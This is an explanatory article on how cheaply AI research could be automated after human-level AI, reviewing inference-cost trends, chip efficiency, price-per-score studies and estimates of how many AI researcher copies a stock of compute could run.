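# Cheap compute and very large AI research workforces after human-level AI

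## The argument and the terms it uses

People do AI research almost entirely at computers, and AI systems now do a growing share of the work. If a system becomes able to do all of it as well as a human expert, its owner can run as many copies as it has chips for. A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, whereas copying an AI model takes about as long as copying any other large file. Economists, forecasters and AI companies have tried to estimate how many AI researchers an organisation could run at once, what they would cost, and how much faster AI would then improve.

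The argument that the effect would be large has five steps:

1. Copying a trained AI model costs almost nothing.
2. Running one copy costs far less than creating the model did.
3. The cost of running an AI system of any given ability keeps falling.
4. Once AI can do AI research, a rich organisation can therefore run a very large number of AI researchers.
5. That many researchers speed up AI progress, and the progress makes the next AI researchers better or cheaper to run, so the workforce grows again.

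Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reduce the chain to two steps: AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the enlarged workforce builds AI systems that enlarge it further. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, co-wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. An AI that matches an ordinary expert would be enough to start the chain, and no step requires one cleverer than the best people, since the effect comes at first from the number of automated researchers and their low cost.

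### Where the idea comes from

The feedback loop is the oldest part of the argument. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine on the level of a baby would probably follow at many times the expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, explain its own construction to it and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good guessed that the date would be 1978. The version people still quote comes from his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such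 a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

In Good's 1962 essay, machines improve mainly in quality rather than number, though Good notes that several could link up closely enough to act as one. The idea of a machine workforce came later. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson wrote total labour as L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace people. H grows as slowly as the human population. U grows as fast as the demand for labour, because investors add machines whenever a machine's earnings justify its price. Hanson was modelling the whole economy, of which AI research was only a small part.

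*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) states explicitly that computer simulations of particular human brains are software, so anyone who has one can copy it cheaply. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers AI in general and the case in which plentiful hardware is already available when the software arrives, known as a hardware overhang.

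### Training, inference and experiments

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that calculates with them. Training sets the weights. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model while a program gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. In later stages, the model attempts problems, such as ones in mathematics or programming, and the program adjusts the weights to reinforce whatever led to correct answers. A large training run can occupy a data centre for three months or more.

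Inference means running the finished model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of a word, and writes them one at a time. Each token requires calculation, generally more for a model with more weights, so AI companies charge by the million tokens and the token serves as a rough unit of machine labour. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. For example, it writes code, runs it, reads the output and continues. A day of such work amounts to a long string of tokens, much of it reasoning that no person reads.

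Both costs grow with the size of the model. Beyond that, the cost of training depends on how much text the model trains on, and the cost of running a copy depends on how much text that copy handles. A model trains on vastly more text than any worker could read or write in a lifetime, so a day's work by one copy costs a minute fraction of what the model cost to create. The developer also pays for training only once, however many copies then run, and the chips that did the training are free afterwards to run them. None of this makes inference cheap in total. A popular model serves a great many users, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates that a developer does best to divide its compute about evenly between training and inference. (Compute is the usual word for computing hardware, or for the number of calculations done on it.)

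Experiments also use compute. A researcher who has an idea for a better training method has to test it, usually by training small models with and without the change and comparing them. An AI researcher would need inference compute to think up and program the experiment and experiment compute to run it, and may well need more of the second. Outsiders know little about how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want companies to report this, because estimates of how far research could speed up depend on it.

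### What AI researchers do all day

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, working out what to try next). This division is rather coarse for tracking automation. Official job descriptions are even coarser. The first task that the standard American database of occupations lists for computer scientists is roughly to solve problems that involve computers. The research group Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list of the tasks in AI research, with six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

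A researcher might work on a team whose model makes mistakes in long calculations. The researcher decides that fixing this is worth a few weeks, designs a new set of practice problems that might help, writes the code, assembles the problems, and starts several small training runs. The researcher then checks whether the error rate fell, and whether that was because of the new problems or luck. If the result holds up, the researcher reports it, and colleagues add the change to the next large training run. A mistake at any step can waste the work done in all the others.

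OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch AI's phases to classify the tokens that the company's own coding agents produced. It reports that between January and August 2026 the agents' output grew in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in the monitoring of runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. How much planning's small share matters depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that great insights come years apart and that most progress is incremental, made by scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. On that view, agents already do much of the work that produces progress. Someone who thinks that choosing the right problem is most of the job would give the growth in output less weight.

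### Human-level AI and the researcher-equivalent

Here, human-level AI means an AI system that does the tasks of AI research, including deciding what to work on, as well as a human expert. It does not have to drive, nurse or practise law, so the standard is narrower than most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, uses "AGI" only for systems that beat at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. AI research may well be automated before most other work because it is digital, many of its results are easy to score, and the companies that build AI know it better than they know other fields. OpenAI says that by September 2026 it had an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That system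 is not yet human-level AI by the definition used here.

To speak of a workforce one needs a unit. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI activity that yields as much research work as one full-time human researcher. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* measures AI research effort in much this way, by the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. The usual method of counting is a division:

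researcher-equivalents = tokens the organisation can generate per day ÷ tokens needed for one researcher's day of work

The number of chips and the efficiency of the model determine the numerator. For the denominator, which is harder to estimate, Chan and colleagues use the number of tokens that models produce on tasks that would take a person a working day. This gives a count of researchers only if the models do those tasks as well as the person would. Epoch AI runs a similar calculation for "digital workers" in general, but includes only tasks that AI can already perform. The number of workers it calculates therefore applies to those tasks, and is of little use for jobs that also include others.

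A concurrent agent, by contrast, is one continuously running session of a model. Companies can count these exactly, but the number of researchers each one is equivalent to changes with each new model and differs from task to task. In mid-August 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI does not treat this as a rough quadrupling of its research staff. It expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such figures, and over the preceding six months a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An agent can also do more than one researcher's work, since it works through the night and may read and type far faster than any person.

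A deeper problem is that counting researcher-equivalents assumes that ability can be added up. A very large number of mediocre researchers may never produce what one exceptional researcher does. The same compute could also run fewer copies that think faster or for longer, and a headcount would not include the gain. Researcher-equivalents are still the best common measure available, but a figure in the millions does not mean millions of independent scientists.

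### What is measured and what is disputed

Hardly anyone disputes that copying a model is nearly free, or that running one copy costs little compared with training the model. Both follow from how the technology works. The cost of a given ability also keeps falling, which researchers measure by recording each year the cheapest model that reaches a certain score on a test. Prices measured on tests may not carry over to the long, untidy tasks of research, but the downward trend is not in question.

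The estimate of a very large workforce is partly arithmetic and partly a guess about what a human-level AI would cost to run. Chan and colleagues say their count assumes running costs like those of today's systems. The costs might be much higher. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), about his talk with Shulman that year, points out that if hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will probably appear near the limit of what its builders can afford, leaving them little to spend on running more copies.

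Most of the disagreement is about what a large workforce would achieve. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working on the same thing for ten, because some ideas depend on earlier ones and some experiments can't be sped up. Chan and colleagues name four frictions: new ideas get harder to find and extra researchers duplicate one another's work; compute and data run short; some tasks are hard to automate; and some processes, such as long training runs, take time. They still think a large acceleration is possible. They suggest that because progress would surely slow a great deal if AI companies had a tenth of their present researchers, having ten times as many should speed it up. The comparison shows that research labour matters at present, but it is weaker evidence about adding people, because a company that lost nine tenths of its staff would keep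 its most valuable projects going, while one that grew tenfold would have to add less promising ones.

Even a real speed-up in research does not necessarily lead to further speed-ups. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the photocopier, which saved time for researchers, including those who designed photocopiers, but did not lead to an explosion in photocopying. For AI research to keep accelerating without more hardware, each doubling of research effort must continue to yield at least a doubling in software performance.

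### Two meanings of cheap compute

"Cheap compute" can mean a low price per calculation. This is the price that chip makers bring down when they fit more computing power into a chip for the same money. It can also mean a low price for a fixed capability, the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given level of performance. The two are connected:

cost of a researcher's day of work = calculations needed for that work × price per calculation

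Better chips lower the price per calculation. Better training methods lower the number of calculations needed by letting a small model match an older, larger one. More efficient software for running models also lowers that number. The price of a fixed capability reflects both the price per calculation and the number of calculations.

Early forecasts relied on the price per calculation. They predicted that steady improvement in chips would make computers as powerful as the brain inexpensive, and that human-level AI would follow within a few decades. Critics replied that people could have powerful hardware and still not know how to program a mind. This objection does not apply to the five-step argument, which starts after somebody has the program. From then on, an employer of AI researchers cares about the cost of a day of competent work, regardless of whether savings come from the chip or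 the model.

The cost of running AI can fall much faster through more efficient models than through cheaper compute. Epoch AI found in *The plunging price of thought* (2026) that the price of a fixed level of AI capability has recently fallen faster than the price of compute did in any period on record. New chips also depend on factories and data centres that take years to build, whereas a company can use a more efficient model almost as soon as it exists. A workforce of AI researchers would produce such models, which would lower the cost of running more AI researchers on the chips the company already owned. The feedback loop in the last step of the argument therefore runs mainly through software.

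The price per calculation still matters, because together with the budget it determines how many chips an organisation can buy. The price of a fixed capability can begin to fall only after some model has reached that capability, and the first model to do so may be very expensive to run. If a company's first human-level system took up most of a data centre, the company would start with a handful of AI researchers, and that workforce would then grow about as fast as the price fell.

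## How fast the cost of running AI falls

Running AI gets cheaper as chips and software improve. Chips improve at a fairly well-known pace. Software brings larger savings, but they are harder to measure because outsiders see only what AI companies charge, and a company can cut its prices without cutting its costs.

### Better chips

Epoch AI estimates performance per dollar by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Since 2023, performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then began to roughly double each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier.

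AI chips have become more expensive, but their computing power has grown faster than their price. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did at launch in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful. The price a company pays also depends on who designs its chips. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips at their selling price, including profit, and Google's at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google got about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar from its TPU v6e in late 2025 as a buyer of the GB300 did. Neither price includes electricity or the rest of the server.

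### Why chips for agents improve faster

Epoch AI's price series measures peak calculation speed, which is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can serve. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and this often takes longer than the calculations. Operators therefore serve many requests at once, so that a single pass through the weights produces a token for every request. But each request also needs its own cache, which stores intermediate results so that the chip doesn't have to process all the earlier text again for each token. An agent that has worked on a program for hours has a very large cache. Memory size then limits how many such agents a chip can serve, and memory bandwidth (how quickly the chip can read its memory) limits how fast they work.

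SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, describes serving agents as a problem for the whole system. Operators have to move caches quickly between chips, send each conversation to a machine that already holds its cache, and move whatever does not fit into slower memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that the amount of calculation an agent needs relative to memory varies greatly with the model and the job, so no single measure of speed suits every agent. The paper predicts more specialised hardware as a result.

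Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as calculation speed. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once if each has 262,000 tokens in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, one GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s, Nvidia chips of the previous generation, although its lead in peak speed is far smaller.

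Number formats account for some of the difference. A model that works about as well with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones can store its weights in half the memory, and a chip designed for the shorter format can also calculate faster. The price series does not include that gain in speed because Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that does twice as many calculations per second on numbers half as long gets the same score.

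In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all the AI chips sold to date. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold and their peak speed in 8-bit calculations grew 2.6-fold. Much of both increases came from more chips, but the number of agents served per unit of calculation speed rose by a factor of about 1.8 (4.6 ÷ 2.6). If performance per dollar also rose by its usual 49%, the chip cost of running an agent fell by a factor of two to three that year.

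That was probably an unusually good year. Capacity per chip rose eightfold from the H200 to the GB300, but the index predicts only about a 2.2-fold rise from the GB300 to Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin. The index also assumes good software. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted output.

Software tuned to a particular chip can also make the gain look larger. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, replays recordings of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt without becoming too slow. On this test, Nvidia reports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt for its GB300 system as for the H200. This result covers one model at one required speed, with software that Nvidia helped to optimise. Still, agents per megawatt is a useful measure for a company that can get more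 chips but not more electricity.

### Savings from software

A developer can make a small model match a larger one through distillation, which means training the small model on the larger one's output. This is usually easier than training the small model to the same level on ordinary text. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its many weights for each token, so it can store a great deal of knowledge with less computation than a model of the same size that uses them all.

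The type of model that lowers costs most depends on the task. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compared models by the expected cost of getting a correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. New small models had done most to lower this cost for basic arithmetic, large models for questions that require knowledge, and reasoning models for difficult mathematics. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, or having it revise its own answer, rarely improved results enough to justify the expense. Research includes all of these kinds of task, so a new type of small model might make some parts of it much cheaper without changing the cost of others.

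Costs can also fall if models use fewer tokens. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and the customer pays for every one. Pathway, an AI company, has built a small model that reasons internally instead of writing out the steps. TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* reports that this model solved 29.5% of the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test for $0.0007 each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on a low reasoning setting, solved 34.2% at $0.008 each. The result covers one small model on one kind of puzzle, but the potential saving is large.

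Older estimates used the price per token, which leaves out savings of this kind and the extra cost when a model writes more. In an earlier series by Epoch AI, the price of the cheapest model that matched GPT-4 Turbo on a test of general knowledge fell from $15 per million tokens in November 2023 to $0.18 by February 2025. Reasoning models were becoming common by then, and they can cost less per token than an older model but more per question. Newer studies therefore measure the cost of answering a question.

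### The price of a fixed score

The broadest of these studies is *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI co-authored by Luke Emberson. It covers five benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability, in mathematics, hard science and games of skill such as chess, and measures price as the average cost per question. Since 2023, the lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year.

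Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a doctorate-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, with two AI models. In early 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could do it for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004, about 725 times less. This is an extreme case, since a price falling 13-fold a year would fall less than 50-fold in 18 months. TechRadar reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% from 30 July 2026. If the $0.0004 reflects that cut, one pricing decision accounts for a factor of five in the decline.

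Costs fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on the games and 16 to 19 on mathematics. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes the declines as irregular. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the cost of a given score barely changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped steeply in the middle of the year. The average rate therefore doesn't help much in predicting when a particular ability will become affordable.

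The price of a given level of AI performance also falls faster when that level is new. At first, the price falls by about 66% per quarter, a rate that would make it 75 times cheaper in a year. Two years later, it falls by about 32% per quarter, or 4.7 times cheaper in a year. If the decline slows evenly between those two points, a new ability gets about 37 times cheaper in its first year and another 9 times cheaper in its second. Human-level AI would be a new ability, so if it followed this pattern, its price would fall fastest just after it arrived.

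Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. In that case, part of the early fall in price comes from sellers giving up profit, which would not help a company running its own model because it never paid the premium. Engineers may also find the easiest savings first, and those would lower the company's own costs.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives an even higher estimate. Its paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that evaluation costs on Artificial Analysis's general index fall by a factor of about 73 a year, close to the rate Roodman found for new abilities.

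### How much of the fall comes from better algorithms

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of 5 to 10 times a year. The researchers, who work at MIT, took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

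log(cost of the benchmark) = a + b × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time

The term with b accounts for better scores costing more, so c is the rate at which the cost of a constant score changes. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a sensible customer would not choose the others.

They ran the same calculation separately for open-weight models, which any company can download and run. Several providers often compete to offer the same model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. Finally, they removed the effect of better chips, which by the estimate they used lowers costs by 30% a year. The table gives the yearly fall as a factor, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

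| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, without the gain from chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

Algorithmic progress, which here includes better training data and every other technical improvement apart from chips, cut the cost of reaching a given score by a factor of about three a year in both science and mathematics. Chips cut it by a further factor of about 1.4. The remaining factor, about 1.2 in science and 2.5 in mathematics, is the gap between the rate of decline for open-weight models and the rate for the whole group. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this gap to competition, which forces companies to accept lower profits.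 Companies that keep their weights private may also have made faster technical progress, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

Falling profit margins don't lower costs for a company that runs AI researchers on its own chips. Better algorithms and better chips together would lower its costs by a factor of about 4.6 a year, well below the factor of 13 in Roodman's report. Without new chips, the factor would be about three. Both numbers depend on which models one includes. Across all open-weight models with a GPQA Diamond score, efficient or not, costs fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and better chips accounted for all of that fall.

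The dates probably explain part of the difference between 13 and 5 to 10. Roodman's series includes 2023, when AI services were new and very expensive, and the steep declines of mid-2026. Gundlach's group had no prices from either period. In both studies, higher levels of ability get cheaper faster. In the MIT data, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7.

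### Prices and what it costs to provide AI

Profit margins can distort these figures in the other direction too. Nils Lehr, replying to Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so customers may pay less than the service costs. A subsidy covering a constant share of the cost would make every price too low without changing how fast prices fall. Only a growing subsidy would exaggerate the trend. Price competition did intensify in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

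If demand for AI outgrows the supply of chips, however, prices may stop falling even while engineers keep lowering the cost of each token. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in a year as prices fell. A shortage would also affect a company that owns its chips, because it could have sold the chip time it uses for its own research to customers.

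### Why the newest models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year on all three benchmarks, while reaching a fixed score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. The best models were larger than their predecessors and reasoned for longer. The estimate is rough because only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark.

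Both trends can hold because the falling price is that of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while the rising price is that of the model with the highest score. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of inference becoming 10 times cheaper while the next small improvement in performance takes 100 times as much inference. The best model then costs 10 times as much to run as before, although last year's level of performance costs a tenth of what it did.

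AI's progress depends more on this extra spending in some subjects than in others. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant. In mathematics and programming, the best models improved only 14% and 12% faster, respectively, than models at constant cost. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that training by trial and error, which has helped most with mathematics and code, makes a model better without directly making it more expensive to run.

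The newest models were still expensive in September 2026. Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on its general index, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic had cut the charge for writing text to the cache by 75%, but the new model's longer answers and reasoning added more to the cost than the cut saved. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 on the same index, against 66 for Fable 5.1, and cost roughly a third as much to run as Fable 5.

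The first human-level AI would probably be a model of this expensive kind, and its owner might not use later savings to run it more cheaply. Semafor's *Why companies are penny-pinching on tokens* observed that fast-moving companies will pay extra for a model that performs 10% to 20% better. An AI company could likewise spend each saving on a more capable AI researcher instead of more copies of the old one.

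### From exam questions to research

All of these estimates rely on benchmarks, and developers may train their models specifically to do well on them. Some of the benchmarks in Roodman's report include random elements that make this harder. Tom's Hardware notes that costs fell faster on the benchmarks without random elements, so tuning probably accounts for some of the measured decline, though it is unlikely to account for most of it. Even on the games, which showed the slowest decline of any subject, the cost of a given score fell at least sevenfold each year.

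A more serious problem is that research takes an agent many steps, whereas a model can answer an exam question in one go. In an analysis by Bai and colleagues, described by the cloud-services company DoiT, agents fixing faults in real software used up to 1,000 times as many tokens as models that only reasoned or chatted about code. One run could use 30 times as many tokens as another. Most of the expense came from text the agents read, so writing shorter answers would save much less here than on an exam.

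SWE-bench Verified, which consists of such software faults, is the closest of these benchmarks to research work, but it has the least data. The best estimate is that costs fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, though the interval in the table includes no fall at all.

Research also involves checking. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article who writes as Mira argued that a price per benchmark score leaves out failed attempts, the software around the model, and the person who approves the result. The cost of work that somebody can rely on would then fall much more slowly. In simplified form:

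cost of a finished piece of work = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an attempt costs $10 in tokens, a person's time to check it costs $50, and half of all attempts succeed. A finished piece of work then costs $120 on average. If tokens become 13 times cheaper, it still costs about $102. Raising the success rate to 90% would save far more, because the person would check fewer failures. The work would then cost about $67, even at the old token price. A human-level AI could do the checking too. If checking also became 13 times cheaper, the finished work would cost about $9, apart from any experiments it required.

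## How many AI researchers a stock of compute can run

Forecasters estimate the size of an AI workforce by dividing the available compute by the compute one AI researcher needs. AI companies publish neither number, so forecasters infer them from the compute used to train a model, the computing power of the brain, the number of tokens in a day's work, or the number of agents a chip can serve. The estimates range from about 100,000 to nearly two billion, partly because some cover a single company and others cover all the AI chips in the world.

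### Reusing the chips that trained the model

The chips that trained a model can afterwards run copies of it:

copies = compute used in training ÷ compute needed to run one copy for the whole period

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 calculations and that running it would take 10^14 per second. He used "human-level" to mean able to do any intellectual work that a person could do remotely, which is much broader than AI research. The training compute could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year. That would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel.

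Karnofsky took both numbers, with some adjustment, from a report by Ajeya Cotra that used the brain as a guide to how much compute such an AI would need. The number of copies depends on the ratio between them, so an AI that needed twice as much compute both to train and to run would still give 300 million copies.

For language models, the ratio depends mainly on how much text the model trained on. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, and running the model takes about two. The compute used to train a model is therefore enough to generate roughly three times as much text as it trained on, whatever the model's size.

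*Counting AGIs* (2024) describes a similar calculation that Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made for a real model, GPT-4. Davidson estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 3 × 10^25 calculations over 115 days, so its chips did about 3 × 10^18 per second. GPT-4 needed around 10^12 calculations per token, so the same chips could write three million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. Running that many copies for 115 days is equivalent to running fewer than 100,000 for a full year. Karnofsky's figure is about 3,000 times higher. On these assumptions, Karnofsky's imaginary AI needs 10 times as much compute to run as GPT-4 but more than 30,000 times as much to train.

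Davidson expected the number of copies to grow with each generation. If a new model has 10 times as many weights and trains on 10 times as much text, it takes 100 times as much compute to train but only 10 times as much to run. Its owner could then run three million copies, and 30 million a generation later.

Other assumptions lead to very different results. *Counting AGIs* considers a model trained with about 2 × 10^29 calculations, roughly the most that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030. If the compute needed to run a model rises in proportion to the compute used to train it, at GPT-3's ratio, the company could run only about 8,000 copies at 13 tokens per second. At GPT-4's ratio, it could run about 500,000. If running the model instead takes the same compute as running GPT-4, it could run about six billion.

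Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model through a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, which is evidence against assuming flat running costs. *Counting AGIs* projects that training compute will grow about fourfold a year until 2029. If the cost of a day's research grew as fast as the cost of those benchmarks, each generation's training chips would run no more AI researchers than the last generation's, and perhaps fewer.

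The method also counts only the chips used for one training run. A reader of *Counting AGIs* objected that a company with human-level AI could outbid almost everyone else to rent chips, because it could turn them directly into skilled labour. Most of the world's AI chips might then run AI workers, whichever company owned the model.

### Comparing chips with brains

Older forecasts often treated the brain as a computer and asked how many brains a set of chips could match:

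copies = calculations the chips do per second ÷ 10^15

The 10^15 figure comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that this many calculations per second would be enough to do tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, which might be very hard to create.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI applied the method to OpenAI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). They estimated from press reports that OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Chips running a language model reach only a fraction of their top speed, which the group assumed was 5% to 30%. That gave around 10^25 calculations per day. A brain doing 10^15 calculations per second would do about 8.6 × 10^19 per day, so OpenAI's chips were equivalent to roughly 100,000 brains.

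One H100 does about 10^15 calculations per second at top speed, roughly the figure used here for one human brain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had about 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. At full speed, those chips would equal about 15 million brains, but in practice they would equal far fewer.

Nobody knows the brain's computing power to within a factor of ten. Karnofsky's figure for human-level AI is only 10^14 calculations per second, which would raise the estimate for OpenAI from 100,000 workers to a million. A greater difficulty is that language models don't work like brains. Denain's group estimated that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion calculations per token. A computer matching the brain at 10^15 calculations per second could therefore generate about 1,700 to 10,000 tokens per second. People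 think at around 380 words per minute, or about eight tokens per second. If a model's token were worth as much as a token of human thought, the model would need hundreds of times less compute than a brain. That assumption is doubtful, because much of what the brain does never becomes words.

### Counting tokens

Denain's group based its main estimate on token counts and used the brain only for comparison. It estimated both OpenAI's daily token output and the number of tokens in a day's work in two ways.

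OpenAI's daily token output can be estimated from its chips or from its usage. Its chips could perform about 10^25 calculations a day, and each token took 100 to 600 billion, which implies roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens. On the usage side, ChatGPT was probably sending about four billion messages a day. If each message took 4,000 tokens and business users added 25% to the total, output was 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gives about 19 trillion.

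The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate. A person thinking at 380 words per minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's thinking by 80 million people. Denain's group also looked at how many tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to eight million for an eight-hour day of such tasks. On that basis, OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was seven million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

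Chan and colleagues adapted the method to AI researchers. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10^13 tokens per day and a researcher's day at 5 × 10^5 tokens:

10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers

They allowed for a tenfold error in either direction in the length of a researcher's day, giving a range of two million to 200 million AI researchers. The capacity figure is probably too low by now, because it is no higher than the estimate for 2025 and the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

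### What RE-Bench can show about a day's research

The figure of 5 × 10^5 tokens comes from RE-Bench, a benchmark that Wijk and colleagues developed at METR. It consists of open-ended engineering problems from AI research, such as making code run faster on an AI chip. Human experts and AI agents worked on the same problems for up to eight hours. In that time, the agents wrote about 500,000 tokens on average.

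The agents also read about 29 million tokens, nearly 60 for every one they wrote, because an agent that calls a tool hundreds of times has to reread its instructions, code and earlier results at each step. If reading a token took as much compute as writing one, a researcher's day would take 29.5 million tokens, and OpenAI's compute could run about 340,000 AI researchers instead of 20 million.

Reading takes much less compute than writing, though, especially when the text is already in the cache. Cached text makes up more than 85% of the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Suppose that 85% of the 29 million tokens were in the cache and took a fiftieth as much compute as written ones, and that the rest took a fifth as much. These ratios are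 close to those in the prices some AI companies charge. The reading would then take as much compute as writing another 1.4 million tokens. This rough correction would cut the workforce by three quarters, to about five million.

An eight-hour AI run may not be worth eight hours of an expert's time, because the value of AI time relative to human time depends on the length of the job. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents used models from 2024, and newer ones can work for much longer. But the problems were also unusually well defined. Each came with a clear goal and a score, so nobody had to decide whether it was worth solving.

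A run cost roughly $120 in tokens, while METR paid a human expert about $1,900 on average. Denain's group found a similar gap for GPT-5. On a programming task that would take an engineer an hour, GPT-5 cost $1 to $10 and the engineer would cost $50 to $100.

Newer models tend to write more. The range for GPT-5 on METR's tasks extends to 16 times the RE-Bench figure. Using that range in the calculation by Chan and colleagues gives 1.3 to 12.5 million researchers, without accounting for reading.

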